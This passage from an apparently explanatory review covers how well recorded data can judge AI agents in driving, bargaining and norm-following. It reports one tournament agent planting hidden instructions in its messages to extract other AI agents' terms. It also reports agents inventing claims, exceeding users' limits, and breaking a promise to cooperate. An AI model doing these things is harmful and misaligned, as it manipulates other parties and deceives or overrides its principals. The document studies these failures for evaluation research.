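NC is 1 if the car causes no collision and DAC is 1 if it stays on the road. A serious failure in either makes the score 0, though hitting a stationary object only halves it. EP is the car's progress as a share of an estimated safe maximum, TTC is 1 if the car never comes too close to a collision, and C is 1 if the ride is comfortable. The score no longer depends on how similar the car's path is to the human driver's. If the car merges safely in front of the van and its progress is 0.9, it scores 0.96, and if it waits and its progress is 0.6, it scores 0.83.

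To check the new score, the researchers ran 151 planners through 396 scenarios and compared the results with 15-second closed-loop simulations on nuPlan. For each of the five planner types, the new score correlated better with closed-loop driving than the older displacement-based score did.

Replacing the replayed traffic in the closed-loop simulations with reactive vehicles had little effect on the correlation, but shortening the simulations from 15 seconds to 4 raised it. The planners' accumulating errors may therefore have affected the correlation more than other drivers' reactions did.

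However, the reactive vehicles in that experiment only followed the middle of their lane and adjusted their speed to the vehicle ahead, so they could slow down behind a merging car but not change lanes to make room for it. The 151 planners also differed widely in quality, and some only held a constant speed. The vehicles' reactions might not change the correlation across such a varied group but still affect which of two good planners performs better. *nuPlan-R* (2025) replaced the rule-based vehicles with ones controlled by learned models and reports that they behave more realistically and more diversely. Repeating the comparison with these vehicles would test the finding more rigorously.

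### Rankings that change in closed loop

By 2026, enough developers had published results on both kinds of benchmark for others to compare them. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*, collected the scores of eight planners on NAVSIM and on Bench2Drive, a closed-loop benchmark with reactive traffic. The rank correlation was 0.90, and 25 of the 28 possible pairs of planners came in the same order on both. For seven planners with displacement errors, the published figures give a rank correlation of only 0.14, counting a lower error as better. (Wang and colleagues report a somewhat stronger relationship, which their own table doesn't support.)

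All three reversals occurred among the better planners, the ones a developer would most want to choose between. SafeDrive scored 91.6 on NAVSIM, ahead of VADv2 (89.3) and Hydra-NeXt (88.6), but on Bench2Drive it scored 66.8, behind VADv2 (76.2) and Hydra-NeXt (73.9). DriveSuprim and SparseDriveV2 also swapped first and second place. Some of this may be chance, because the gaps on Bench2Drive were between 6 and 9 points and the same planner's score can vary by about 5 points between runs.

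Wang and colleagues blame SafeDrive's fall on excessive caution. It had the best scores for avoiding collisions and staying on the road, but it made less progress than the two leading planners. They argue that Bench2Drive penalises slow driving. However, they also say that most of these scores come from a protocol that reports slow driving separately and relaxes the time limit, so the penalty can explain little of the fall. Bench2Drive also uses longer routes, computer-generated scenes and reactive traffic, and the comparison can't separate the effects of these differences.

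*When the Score Becomes the Target* (Zhu, Qu and colleagues, 2026) is more informative because it changes one thing at a time. It compares five planners before and after their developers optimised them for benchmark scores, mostly through reinforcement learning. Each planner drove through the same 288 scenes in closed loop, making a new plan every half second, while the other traffic repeated its recorded movements.

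The researchers changed only how the simulated car carried out its plans. In one version, a controller steered the car along the planned path as closely as the car's motion allowed. In the other, the simulator moved the car directly to the position the plan specified. The table shows how much optimisation changed each planner's average score, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Planner | Change when a controller steers | Change when the simulator moves the car |
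|---|---|---|
| ReCogDrive, small | +0.218 | −0.236 |
| ReCogDrive, large | +0.158 | −0.200 |
| Qwen-Drive | +0.136 | −0.388 |
| NoRD | +0.186 | +0.156 |
| TOAD | +0.073 | +0.093 |

For three of the five planners, optimisation helped in one version and hurt in the other, even though the first plan in each scene was identical. In a separate test where Qwen-Drive had to stick to its first plan, changing how the car moved made almost no difference to its score. The problem came from repeated planning. In an earlier set of runs without the controller, most of the optimised Qwen-Drive's plans slowed the car, but each new plan tended to set a higher speed than the previous one had. This repeatedly delayed braking, and in some scenes the car left the road.

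The failures in the version without a controller show that a good plan at one moment is weak evidence of good driving over several seconds. They don't show that these planners are dangerous on the road, because real cars can't jump to a planned position and the version with a controller is closer to ordinary driving. The traffic was the same recording throughout, so other drivers' reactions didn't affect these results.

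Closed-loop tests can also show differences in driving style that an average hides. *WorkIng* (2026) tested two planners at simulated motorway roadworks. Their overall scores were 0.65 and 0.63, too close to rank from a single run over 85 routes. One drove more aggressively and completed more of its routes, while the other broke fewer rules. This trade-off can't appear in the study's open-loop replay, because the recording fixes how far the car gets.

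Recordings may still predict which planners of the same design will do well in closed loop. Wang and colleagues cite research by Waymo, which operates driverless taxis, in which prediction loss and closed-loop failures both fell as planners of the same design received more data and computing power. The relationship did not hold across different designs. The Hanabi agents followed a similar pattern when they learned from more games.

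### When partners' reactions can be ignored

A replay stays approximately correct even when the tested car drives differently from the recorded driver, as long as other road users would not have reacted to the difference. For example, a cyclist on a separate path will probably ride the same way whether the car travels at 40 or 45 kilometres per hour. But a van heading for the same gap as the car might react, and the longer its driving would have differed from the recording, the less reliable the replay becomes.

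Ignoring reactions can also be harmless if the evaluator only needs to know which of two planners is better, and reactions would affect both about equally. Zhu and colleagues report one such case on nuPlan. The planner Plan-R1 scored higher with reinforcement learning than without it in both tests, by 0.034 with replayed traffic and by 0.067 with reactive traffic.

Replay is misleading when a plan depends on someone giving way. In dense traffic, a gap may open only after the merging car edges forward and another driver decides to let it in. A replayed driver never makes that decision. A planner that signals its intentions clearly and one that gives no warning get the same response, so the test can't measure how well either negotiates for space.

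Replay can overrate or underrate a planner. Wang and colleagues argue that it overrates aggressive planners, because a recorded driver whom the car cuts off never brakes suddenly or swerves into someone else. They think it also overrates timid planners, which could cause a deadlock in real traffic. They didn't test either claim. The van example shows that replay can underrate a planner too, since it turns a merge that a real driver would have made room for into a crash.

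Evaluators can correct for such crashes, but the correction can hide bad driving. *NAVSIM* doesn't penalize the tested car when another vehicle hits it from behind, which is reasonable when the other vehicle is a recording that can't brake. But a planner could also brake hard in front of the van for no reason and escape the collision penalty. The researchers acknowledge that their score gives little weight to what happens behind the car, and they recommend using reactive simulators alongside it.

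In Hanabi, replay would fail almost immediately. If an agent discards a different card from the one in the recording, its partner's next recorded hint may be about a card the agent no longer holds. Meetings are closer to Hanabi than to motorway driving, where most traffic around a car would have moved in much the same way without it. Nearly everything Ruth writes to Ines's assistant responds to something the assistant has said.

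## Can negotiating skill be judged from recorded bargaining?

Negotiations are easier to score than most social interactions because prices are numbers. An evaluator who knows what each side wanted can grade a finished negotiation with simple arithmetic. It is much harder to work out from the same record how another negotiator would have done, because that negotiator would have made different offers, and the record doesn't show how the other side would have responded to them.

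### Surplus, joint gain and efficiency

Suppose Ines asks her assistant to buy a used bicycle. She would pay up to 100 euros, and the seller would accept 60 or more. These limits are their reservation values, the worst terms each would accept before walking away. A party's surplus is the difference between the price and its limit. At a price of p, Ines gains 100 − p and the seller gains p − 60, so their joint gain is

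(100 − p) + (p − 60) = 40

The joint gain is 40 euros whatever price they agree on, and the price only determines how they divide it. At 80 euros, each gets half. At 95, Ines gets an eighth. If they don't agree on a price, they lose the whole 40.

A deal is Pareto efficient if no other deal would make one side better off without making the other worse off. When price is the only issue, every price from 60 to 100 is efficient. But suppose the seller could fit new tyres for 5 euros, and Ines would value them at 15. A price of 80 without the tyres gives each side a surplus of 20, while a price of 90 with them gives each side 25, so leaving out the tyres reduces the joint gain by 10 euros.

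Delay can also reduce the gain. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), a study of supply-chain bargaining, measures efficiency with and without a discount for delay. If the joint gain from a deal shrinks by 5 percent each round, 40 euros becomes about 34 after three rounds. The study compares AI agents with theoretically rational bargainers, who would agree within two rounds whenever a deal could benefit both sides.

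### What a finished transcript can be scored for

If an evaluator knows both limits and the relevant facts, a transcript of the bicycle sale can provide evidence on at least six points.

| Measure | Example |
|---|---|
| Share of surplus | Ines gets 20 of the 40 euros |
| Value left unclaimed | Nobody mentions the tyres, which would have added 10 euros |
| False statements | The assistant invents a rival seller who is asking for 65 |
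| Leaked information | The assistant reveals that Ines would pay 100 |
| Concession pattern | The assistant raises its offer from 65 to 80 and asks for nothing in return |
| Obedience to instructions | The assistant agrees to 105 despite Ines's limit |

Evaluators need information from outside the conversation to identify false statements. *BazaarBench* (2026), which tests AI agents in consumer marketplaces, checks their claims against records of who owns an item, its condition, and what the agents have already promised. Without such a check, an agent that got a low price by inventing a rival seller would seem to have bargained well. Evaluators also need to check separately whether an agent followed its user's instructions, because it can close a deal that the user never authorised. *The Automated but Risky Game*, a study of AI agents buying from and selling to each other, found cases of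 agents overspending and making unreasonable deals.

Negotiators can also earn similar surpluses while behaving very differently. In *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2025), agents based on GPT-4o earned about as much as people did. People tended to look for fair exchanges, while the agents made concessions to get their offers accepted. A more demanding partner could exploit these concessions, even though they made little difference to the surplus in this study.

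### An offer that nobody made

Suppose Ines's old assistant made a take-it-or-leave-it offer of 80 euros, which the seller accepted, and a new assistant would have offered 70. Ines's surplus would have been 30 if the seller accepted and 0 if not, but the record doesn't show which. If the seller would accept 70 with probability q, her expected surplus is 30q, which beats the old assistant's 20 only if q is above two thirds. Off-policy estimators can't determine q because the old assistant never offered 70.

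People sometimes refuse profitable offers because they feel insulted or hope for a better one tomorrow, so an evaluator who knows the seller's limit of 60 can't be sure that the seller would accept 70.

Monotonicity can fill some of the gaps. This is the assumption that a seller who accepts one price would accept any higher price, and that one who refuses a price would refuse any lower price. For example, a seller who refuses 70 would also refuse 65.

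| Recorded offer | Seller's answer | New assistant's offer | Would the seller accept? | Ines's surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | Accepted | 90 | Yes | 10 |
| 80 | Accepted | 70 | Unknown | 0 or 30 |
| 70 | Refused | 65 | No | 0 |
| 70 | Refused | 75 | Unknown | 0 or 25 |

In the two cases where monotonicity determines the seller's answer, the new assistant does no better than the old one. It either pays more than it needed to for a bicycle or fails to buy one that the old assistant also failed to buy. To do better on a recorded sale, it has to make an offer to which the seller's answer is unknown.

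Records of many similar sales can help if the old assistant varied its offers. If it offered 70 euros to a hundred sellers and 60 accepted, the expected surplus from that offer is about 18 euros, slightly worse than a guaranteed 20. The evaluator has to assume that the next seller resembles those hundred.

Monotonicity is also less reliable in longer negotiations. A seller who refuses 70 on Monday may accept 65 on Friday after another buyer drops out. An opening offer of 90 might encourage the seller to hold out for 95. When a deal has several parts, the evaluator may not know which of two offers is better for the seller. For example, an offer of 70 with new tyres is worse than 68 without them if the tyres cost the seller more than 2.

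### Human bargaining corpora and fixed tasks

Researchers have collected thousands of negotiations between people whose private values are known because the experimenters assigned them. In *CaSiNo* (Chawla, Ramirez and colleagues, 2021), participants played neighbours at a campsite who had to divide packages of food, water and firewood. The researchers collected more than a thousand conversations, labelled the persuasion strategies in some of them, and looked for correlations between those strategies and how well people did. Such correlations don't show which strategies work, because a person may, for instance, plead for water when the negotiation is already going badly.

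In *Are LLMs Effective Negotiators?*, Kwon, Weiss and colleagues (2024) turned CaSiNo and three other collections into 35 fixed tasks. In some, a model had to say what it stood to gain or what its partner wanted most. In others, it had to label a message or write the next one. GPT-4 averaged 81 percent on questions about the starting situation, although a simple program could have answered them all correctly. It was the best of the models at inferring a partner's priorities, but its ratings of negotiators' satisfaction correlated only weakly with what people had reported.

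Five experts, including some of the researchers, rated replies to 50 conversations from each of two collections. In conversations where people were dividing balls, hats and books, GPT-4 scored 4.47 out of 5 for coherence, nearly the same as the human replies, which scored 4.50. For strategy, GPT-4 scored 4.04 and the human replies 4.39. In the campsite conversations, GPT-4 scored 3.24 for strategy and the human replies 3.38. The models often agreed to unfair offers and missed opportunities. For example, when one partner offered to give up all the firewood, they did not use this in their counteroffers.

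As in Hanabi, similarity to the human move did not reliably indicate quality. In the campsite conversations, Flan-T5, a small model trained on the same collection, shared more wording with the human replies than GPT-4 did, but the experts gave it only 2.79 for strategy. As in SI-Bench, nobody answered the models' replies, so the ratings don't show what an offer would have earned.

Fixed tasks can also draw on real sales. *Evaluating Multi-Turn Bargain Skills in LLM-Based Seller Agents* (Wang, Chong and colleagues, 2025) presents 3,014 tasks that test whether a seller's agent keeps track of what a buyer wants over a long conversation. This skill is useful, but an agent can understand a buyer well and still sell too cheaply.

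### Does knowing what a partner wants lead to better deals?

In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026) had AI agents negotiate car sales with ten terms, including price, colour and warranty. Each agent had randomly assigned priorities. In some negotiations, one or both agents received a ranked summary of the other's priorities. In the table below, 0 is the point at which a party would walk away and 1 is its ideal deal. Each row covers 100 negotiations.

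| Who knows the other's priorities? | Buyer's average | Seller's average | No deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.650 | 0.446 | 13% |
| Buyer only | 0.666 | 0.440 | 12% |
| Seller only | 0.719 | 0.402 | 22% |
| Both | 0.729 | 0.419 | 14% |

Sellers who knew the buyer's priorities did no better than sellers who didn't, and may have done worse. The averages appear to leave out failed negotiations. If those count as 0, informing only the seller lowers the seller's average from 0.39 to 0.31 and leaves the buyer's almost unchanged at about 0.56.

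The agents took in the information. By the middle of a negotiation, informed buyers were right about more than 70 percent of the priorities they mentioned in their private reasoning. Some of this accuracy came from repeating the summary, but even uninformed agents did better than chance. Sellers tended to give buyers what they thought the buyers wanted without asking for anything in return. When buyers and sellers disagreed about features such as the model or the interior, buyers got their choice in 63 to 91 percent of cases, and sellers who conceded didn't get a noticeably higher price.

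The final price depended much more on the first price anyone mentioned than on how much either side cared about price. *How Well Can LLMs Negotiate?* (2024) had already found this effect, known as anchoring, in earlier models. Cosentino and colleagues also tried requiring agents to name something to give and something to ask for before every offer. Among informed agents, the share of failed negotiations rose from 13 to 20 percent, and the deals became no more efficient.

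Information did improve the joint result. When both agents had it, the average distance between their deal and the nearest efficient one fell from 0.084 to 0.053. A fixed test of understanding may therefore help predict whether two agents will find a deal that suits both, but it seems to be a poor predictor of which one will get more. Both agents used the same model, Qwen3-235B, so these results can't show how an informed seller would do against a buyer who bargains differently.

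Old corpora can also supply scenarios for live tests. *From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators* takes scenarios from CaSiNo and other collections. The agents receive private values like those the original participants had, but they negotiate with a partner who answers their offers. A job-interview scenario based on one collection has about 10,000 possible agreements, far more than the recorded conversations could cover.

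### Negotiations among six parties

*Cooperation, Competition, and Maliciousness* (Abdelnabi, Gomaa and colleagues, 2024) tested models that are now long out of date, but its games show how much one agent's result can depend on the others. Six parties negotiate over a project such as an airport. They have to settle five issues, which gives 720 possible deals. Each party has secret scores for the options and a minimum total it will accept. A deal succeeds if it meets the minimums of at least five parties, including the one proposing the project and the one funding it. Only 55 of the 720 deals meet this condition.

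The agents speak in turn for 24 rounds, and the proposer then makes a final offer. The table shows how often that offer succeeded. Except where noted, every agent was GPT-4 and was told to compromise.

| Change to the group | Successful final deals |
|---|---|
| None | 81% |
| The proposer is GPT-3.5 | 50% |
| The parties who benefit from the project are GPT-3.5 | 62% |
| One party other than the proposer is greedy | 57% |
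| The proposer is greedy | 27% |
| One party tries to sabotage the deal | 63% |
| Every agent is GPT-3.5 | 20% |

Each figure comes from about 20 games, so gaps of around ten points could be due to chance. But the same GPT-4 agents, with the same instructions, clearly did worse in some groups than in others. An evaluator who saw only the games with a greedy proposer would underrate the other five agents. Abdelnabi and colleagues also found that final deals could favour a greedy party at the expense of the others, so that party's high score could come from the others' willingness to compromise.

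Because the researchers had assigned the secret scores, they could check each agent's conduct as well as the result. GPT-3.5 proposed deals below its own minimum 19 percent of the time and leaked information about its scores in 25 percent of its public messages. GPT-4's rates were 1.4 and 0 percent, but GPT-4 also judged what counted as a leak.

GPT-4's success also depended on its prompt. The 81 percent figure came from the best of several prompts, and it fell to 60 percent when the researchers removed the step asking agents to infer what the others wanted. Inferring what partners want therefore seems to help a group reach agreement, which fits the finding that information improved the joint result in the car sales.

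### Microsoft's bargaining test

A two-party sale makes it easier to see who got what. In the marketplace part of SocialReasoning-Bench, the tested agent buys a product from a seller that is always Gemini 3 Flash, and Microsoft knows both sides' limits. The outcome score is the buyer's share of the surplus:

score = (buyer's limit − price) / (buyer's limit − seller's limit)

If Ines's assistant paid 98 euros for the bicycle, it would score 2 / 40, or 0.05. The four models Microsoft tested nearly always closed the deal but scored close to zero. Microsoft combines this score with its "reasonable agent" measure of diligence to sort each task into one of four groups.

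| | Diligence below 0.5 | Diligence of 0.5 or more |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome of 0.5 or more | Lucky | Robust |
| Outcome below 0.5 | Negligent | Ineffective |

Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash were ineffective in about 90 percent of the purchases. Results were much better for scheduling meetings, where Gemini 3 Flash was robust in 90 percent of tasks and GPT-4.1 in 63 percent.

Gemini 3 Flash was both the seller and one of the tested buyers. It gained nearly everything as the seller and gave away nearly everything as a buyer, even though the buyer had the higher reasoning setting. A difference in general ability is therefore unlikely to explain that result. The seller always opened the bargaining, with a price above the buyer's limit, so anchoring may have been partly responsible. An evaluator could test this by letting the buyer open, or by having each model play both roles.

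Extra instructions to consult every source and push for the best outcome raised GPT-5.4's score by 0.21 in scheduling and 0.12 in purchases. Microsoft also tested the agents against counterparts that tried to manipulate them. Scheduling outcomes fell substantially for every model except Claude Sonnet 4.6, which refused their requests more often. Purchase outcomes hardly changed, but they were already too close to zero to fall much further.

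### A tournament of negotiating agents

An agent's score depends less on any one counterpart when it negotiates with many. *Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition that MIT researchers held to learn how far theories of human negotiation apply to AI agents. The 253 entrants wrote instructions for agents that all ran on GPT-4o-mini, and every agent negotiated with every other. The roughly 120,000 negotiations covered a chair sale, a lease and a job offer. The researchers measured how much value each agent claimed and created, how quickly it reached agreement, and how favorably its counterpart rated the negotiation.

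Agents with warmer instructions reached more deals. In the lease and job negotiations, they also earned more points overall. But among negotiations that ended in a deal, warm agents earned fewer points. Suppose a warm agent closes 90 percent of its negotiations and earns 18 points from each deal, while a cold agent closes 60 percent and earns 24. The cold agent looks better in a log of completed deals, but over all negotiations it averages 14.4 points, while the warm agent averages 16.2. A company that keeps only its signed contracts could therefore choose the worse negotiator.

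The agent that claimed the most value hid instructions in its messages that made other AI agents reveal what they were prepared to offer, then pressed them for those terms. This success shows skill at exploiting a weakness in AI counterparts that people don't share. Because every counterpart ran on the same model, one weakness could raise the agent's score across the whole tournament. The other agents' ratings of how they felt about the negotiation put it in the bottom 4 percent of entrants.

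The agent with the best combined results prepared carefully before negotiating and had safeguards against revealing its plans. It closed 81 percent of its deals and ranked in the 93rd percentile for value claimed and the 99th for value created. Its counterparts also rated it highly, so it probably didn't succeed by exploiting them.

People also negotiated with the agents, and their ratings of the experience correlated at 0.54 with AI agents' ratings. But Vaccaro and colleagues estimated that ranking the agents reliably would take at least 100 negotiations with people per agent. The 1,550 they had by then would be enough for only about 15 agents.

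### Bargaining for real people over real goods

For a week in December 2025, AI agents traded the belongings of 69 employees of Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. Claude interviewed each employee about what they wanted to buy and sell, and the agents then negotiated without consulting anyone. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) reports that the agents made 186 deals, worth just over 4,000 dollars in total.

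Anthropic ran four versions of the market at the same time. In two, every agent was the stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5. In the other two, each participant had an even chance of getting the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5. Participants exchanged goods according to the deals made in one of the all-Opus markets, but nobody knew which market would count until after a survey. The comparison between the models therefore involves real belongings but relies on deals that were never carried out.

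For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more on average than a Haiku seller, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less than a Haiku buyer. The median price was $12. In one case, the same buyer paid the same seller $65 for a broken folding bicycle when Opus was selling it and $38 when Haiku was. Because the models were randomly assigned, these differences suggest that the model made a real difference to the price. However, the estimates cover only completed sales, and Opus may also have been better at finding good opportunities.

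These figures also show that price alone is a poor measure of the seller's skill, because an item's price depended about as much on which model was buying as on which was selling. A selling agent that met mostly Haiku buyers would have a more impressive record than an equally good one that met mostly Opus buyers. Participants' opinions also revealed little about skill. They rated the fairness of Opus and Haiku deals almost identically, at 4.05 and 4.06 on a scale where 4 meant fair to both sides. Of the 28 people who had each model once in the mixed markets, 11 preferred what they got with Haiku.

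Instructions to bargain aggressively had no significant effect on prices or on the chance of a sale, after accounting for aggressive sellers' higher asking prices. But the price estimates don't separate persuasive bargaining from false claims. One agent invented details about moving into a new home while arranging a day out with a dog. That was harmless, but an agent could just as easily invent a reason for a discount.

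Tests by companies that run marketplaces can look more like field evidence than they are. *FishBargain* (Kong, Han and colleagues, 2025) describes a seller's agent that thousands of people tried on Xianyu, a large Chinese second-hand marketplace. The researchers work for Alibaba, which owns Xianyu, and they also collected 11,130 real bargaining conversations. Their agent made a deal 69 percent of the time, compared with 55 percent for a simpler agent. It also got 15 percent of the range between the seller's lowest price and the asking price, compared with 5 percent for the simpler agent. But GPT-4o decided when a deal had happened and at what price, and the paper doesn't report whether the people who tried the agent sold more. These figures can't show whether the agent was persuasive or the buyers in the test were easy to satisfy.

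A randomised trial on the same marketplace could provide better evidence. According to its registry entry, *AI-Assisted Decision-Making* randomly assigns 2,000 contacts between buyers and real sellers to four conditions to test whether AI assistance helps buyers negotiate. The registry lists the trial as ongoing, with a planned end in May 2026. It will measure how often buyers succeed and how far below the posted price they get. Random assignment makes it unlikely that one group meets easier sellers. But the sellers' lowest acceptable prices are private, so a discount of 20 euros could be nearly all a seller would have conceded or only a small part of it.

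## Can norm-following be judged from recorded conduct?

In Ines's office, there is an unwritten rule that whoever moves a meeting tells the people affected before changing the calendar. Even if her AI assistant's log contains no violations of this rule, it is hard to tell how much credit the assistant deserves, because following a norm takes at least five abilities and a clean log may be evidence of only one or two.

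The assistant has to know the rule and recognise when it applies. For example, it might not think of bringing a meeting forward by ten minutes as moving it. It has to comply even when this makes its task harder, as when telling Ruth in advance gives her a chance to object. If Jonas's assistant moves a meeting without telling anyone, Ines's assistant has to discourage this without starting a feud. If Ines's assistant begins working with another office, where people change the calendar first and expect everyone to check it, it has to notice that convention and adapt.

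| Ability | Written items | Records | Live tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowing the norm | Show whether the agent can state it or judge conduct as people do | Weak evidence, since an agent can comply by accident | Add little |
| Recognising that it applies | Useful only if the question doesn't hint at the norm | Show what the agent did in the situations that came up | Let the evaluator create the situation without announcing it |
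| Complying at a cost | Show what the agent says it would do | Useful if the agent sometimes stood to gain by breaking the norm | Let the evaluator set the cost |
| Responding to violations | Show what the agent would recommend | Useful only if somebody broke the norm | Let a partner break it on purpose |
| Picking up a local convention | Show whether the agent can infer a custom from examples | Show whether its conduct changed after it joined a group | Can use an invented custom that the agent can't already know |

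### Written judgments of what is appropriate

In a typical written test, people rate from 0 to 9 how appropriate some conduct is in a given situation, such as answering a phone call during a job interview. The evaluator asks a model for the same ratings and compares them with the human averages.

A model's ratings can be closer to that average than nearly any person's. Suppose individual ratings typically differ from the group's average by 1.5 points, because people have their own tastes and make careless mistakes. A model that has learned the average from millions of texts might miss it by only 0.5. Such a model is very good at predicting what people in general approve of, which is useful to Ines if she wants a second opinion on a message to Ruth.

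But people who break norms usually know them. Someone who takes a call in a meeting would probably rate it as inappropriate on a questionnaire. As with written questions about beliefs, a model answering the questionnaire also doesn't have to detect the issue itself, and it gives up nothing by condemning the call.

### Promises, reasons and actions in M3-Bench

Xuan and colleagues surveyed interactive tests and found that many record a whole interaction but score only its outcome, so the scores often don't reflect how an agent treated others. In *M3-BENCH*, Xie, Shi and colleagues (2026) separately scored what agents did, the reasons they gave and the messages they sent. Eleven models and 50 people played 24 games, from a single round of the prisoner's dilemma to games with hidden roles. Fixed rules scored the actions, while Claude Opus 4.5 scored the reasons and sorted each message into one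 of 15 types, such as promises, threats and concessions.

In one sample report on a ten-round prisoner's dilemma, an agent wrote in round 9, "I will keep cooperating to the end," but defected in round 10. In another game, Kimi-K2-Thinking cooperated with GPT-5.1 for nine rounds and defected in the tenth. An evaluator who saw only the actions from the first nine rounds would have had no warning, but the judge's score for self-interest in Kimi's reasons rose from an average of 34 out of 100 in the first three rounds to 63 in the next six and 94 in the last.

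Both agents took the same action in round 10, but only the first clearly broke a promise. Both knew it was the final round, so their partners couldn't punish them afterwards, and defecting at that point is the standard game-theoretic choice. Kimi, the second agent, had kept a friendly tone while avoiding a firm commitment about that round. Its conduct may be disappointing, but whether it violated a norm depends on what its partner was entitled to expect.

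Models that reason at length before answering tended to score much better for their reasons than for their messages. In the hardest games, GPT-5 pro averaged 92.0 for reasons, 82.2 for actions and 66.8 for messages, while people averaged 77.5, 80.7 and 84.7 on the same measures. Xie and colleagues conclude that people were more consistent across the three measures than models were, but their averages for the hardest games don't support this for every model. Claude Opus 4.5's three scores were within about 2 points of each other, and people's were within about 7. Similar scores also don't show that an agent keeps its word, because it could be equally mediocre at all three. The share of promises it kept would be a more direct measure.

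An agent's stated reasons may also differ from what caused its action, so Xie and colleagues treat them only as statements that a supervisor could check against the agent's conduct. A promise followed by a defection is worth investigating even if the reasons the agent gave in between are unreliable.

### Comparing a robot's path with a person's

Another approach is to compare an agent's conduct with what people did in the same situation. Researchers who work on social robot navigation, which means moving among people without alarming or obstructing them, record how people walk through corridors and crowds, or how a human operator steers a robot there. They can then score a robot's planned path by its displacement error, as in open-loop driving tests. Averaged over the path, this is

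error = (1/T) Σ_t ‖p_t − p*_t‖

Here p_t is the robot's planned position at moment t, p*_t is the person's recorded position, and T is the number of moments compared.

Suppose Ruth is walking down the middle of a wide corridor. In the recording, Jonas comes toward her, steps 0.6 metres to his right to pass her, and returns to the middle. One robot passes her at the same distance on the left, and a second continues straight toward her. The table shows each robot's distance from Jonas's path at four moments, assuming both move forward at his speed.

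| Robot | Before | Passing begins | Passing ends | After | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passes on the left | 0 m | 1.2 m | 1.2 m | 0 m | 0.6 m |
| Goes straight ahead | 0 m | 0.6 m | 0.6 m | 0 m | 0.3 m |

The robot that would walk into Ruth gets the better score because the measure, like prediction loss in Hanabi, treats the recorded choice as the only acceptable one.

One remedy is to record many people in the same corridor and score the robot against whichever of their paths is closest to its own. This works if at least one of them passed on the left. Another is to score the robot on what the norm protects, for example by measuring how close it comes to Ruth and whether it blocks her way. The robot that passes on the left then scores as well as Jonas. But the evaluator has to decide how close is too close, and that distance differs between a hospital ward and a crowded railway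 platform.

Passing on the left could still be a mistake if everyone in the building keeps right. Ruth might step to her own right, into the robot's path, but she can't react this way in a recording because her movements are already fixed. An evaluator can learn the custom from records of many encounters, but has to let the robot and Ruth meet to find out whether they would sort out a near-collision.

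### Thirty chances in ten thousand episodes

When an evaluator searches a log for violations of a norm, the number that matters is how often the norm applied. Suppose the log covers 10,000 episodes, and the assistant moved someone else's meeting in only 30 of them. It told everyone in advance each time. If its true violation rate is p, the probability of finding no violations in 30 independent cases is (1 − p)^30. The 95 percent upper bound is the rate at which this probability falls to 5 percent:

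(1 − p)^30 = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/30) ≈ 0.095

An assistant that breaks the rule nearly one time in ten could therefore have produced this log. An evaluator who mistakenly used all 10,000 episodes would get an upper bound of 0.03 percent, more than 300 times lower. The bound is approximately 3 divided by the number of cases in which the norm applied.

| Cases where the norm applied, with no violation | Upper bound on the violation rate | Episodes needed at the same frequency |
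|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | 10,000 |
| 100 | 3.0% | about 33,000 |
| 300 | 1.0% | 100,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000,000 |

Even these bounds hold only if the evaluator notices every violation. If the evaluator misses 30 percent of them, the bound for 30 cases rises to 13.6 percent. The cases may also be too similar. If all 30 involved Jonas, who never objects to anything, they are weak evidence of how the assistant treats people who do object.

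The sample is even smaller for cases where following the norm goes against the assistant's interests. Suppose the assistant had something to gain by keeping quiet in only 5 of the 30 cases. Following the norm in all 5 is compatible with a violation rate of up to 45 percent in such cases.

Judging norm-following also requires counting the cases in which the norm applied, which can be harder than spotting violations. If neither the assistant nor the judge recognises that bringing a meeting forward by ten minutes counts as moving it, the case is missing from both the count of violations and the count of cases where the norm applied. An assistant that rarely moves meetings also has few chances to break the rule, so its log is weak evidence of how it would behave if Ines gave it more to do.

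### Good conduct in good company

An agent's conduct may depend on how others behave. Suppose the assistant fails to give notice in 1 percent of cases when everyone else has been keeping the rule, and in 40 percent when someone has recently broken it. In Ines's orderly office, a recent violation precedes only 2 percent of its moves. The assistant's overall violation rate is then

0.98 × 1% + 0.02 × 40% ≈ 1.8%

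If a recent violation preceded half of an office's moves, the rate would be 20.5 percent. Thirty recorded moves from the first office would include, on average, 0.6 that followed a violation, so the log would almost certainly be too small to reveal the difference. The simulated family's recordings had the same problem, since they contained too few broken promises to judge. A longer log from the first office would help only slowly, while a live test can introduce a rule-breaker on the first day.

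### Sharing a lake

In a common-resource game, each player gains by taking more, but the resource collapses if everyone does. *Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) used such a game to test language models that have long since been replaced by newer ones. In its simulation, GovSim, five copies of a model share a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. Each month they privately choose how much to catch, learn what everyone caught, and discuss it. The remaining fish then double, up to the 100-ton limit. The other two versions, about a pasture and a polluted river, use the same arithmetic.

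Taking slightly too much can empty the lake within a season. The five can each take 10 tons from a full lake, because the 50 tons left grow back to 100. If each takes 12 tons instead, the 40 tons left grow only to 80. If each takes 12 again, the 20 tons left grow to 40, which isn't enough for everyone to take 12 in the third month.

Groups of GPT-4o agents kept the resource from running out for all 12 months in 53.3 percent of runs, more than any other model, compared with 46.7 percent for Claude 3 Opus and 40 percent for GPT-4 Turbo. Eight of the 13 models in the main comparison lasted less than two months on average. Groups lasted about four months longer when agents were told that the stock would shrink if everyone took more than a certain amount. This suggests that some groups had failed because they didn't foresee the effect of taking too much, although naming an amount may also have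 given them a limit to agree on.

Piatti and colleagues also tested how well a community copes with a newcomer who hasn't learned its norms. Four GPT-4o agents shared the resource for three months, and then a fifth joined, with instructions to maximise its own profit and ignore the others' welfare. The survival rate fell from 53.3 to 33.3 percent, but with 15 runs in each condition, that is a drop from eight successes to five, which could easily be chance. The average total catch per agent fell more clearly, from 66.0 to 34.8. In one successful run, the newcomer took a large amount in its first month, then took less after the others talked to it about sustainable limits, a conversation that would not have appeared in a record of the original four alone.

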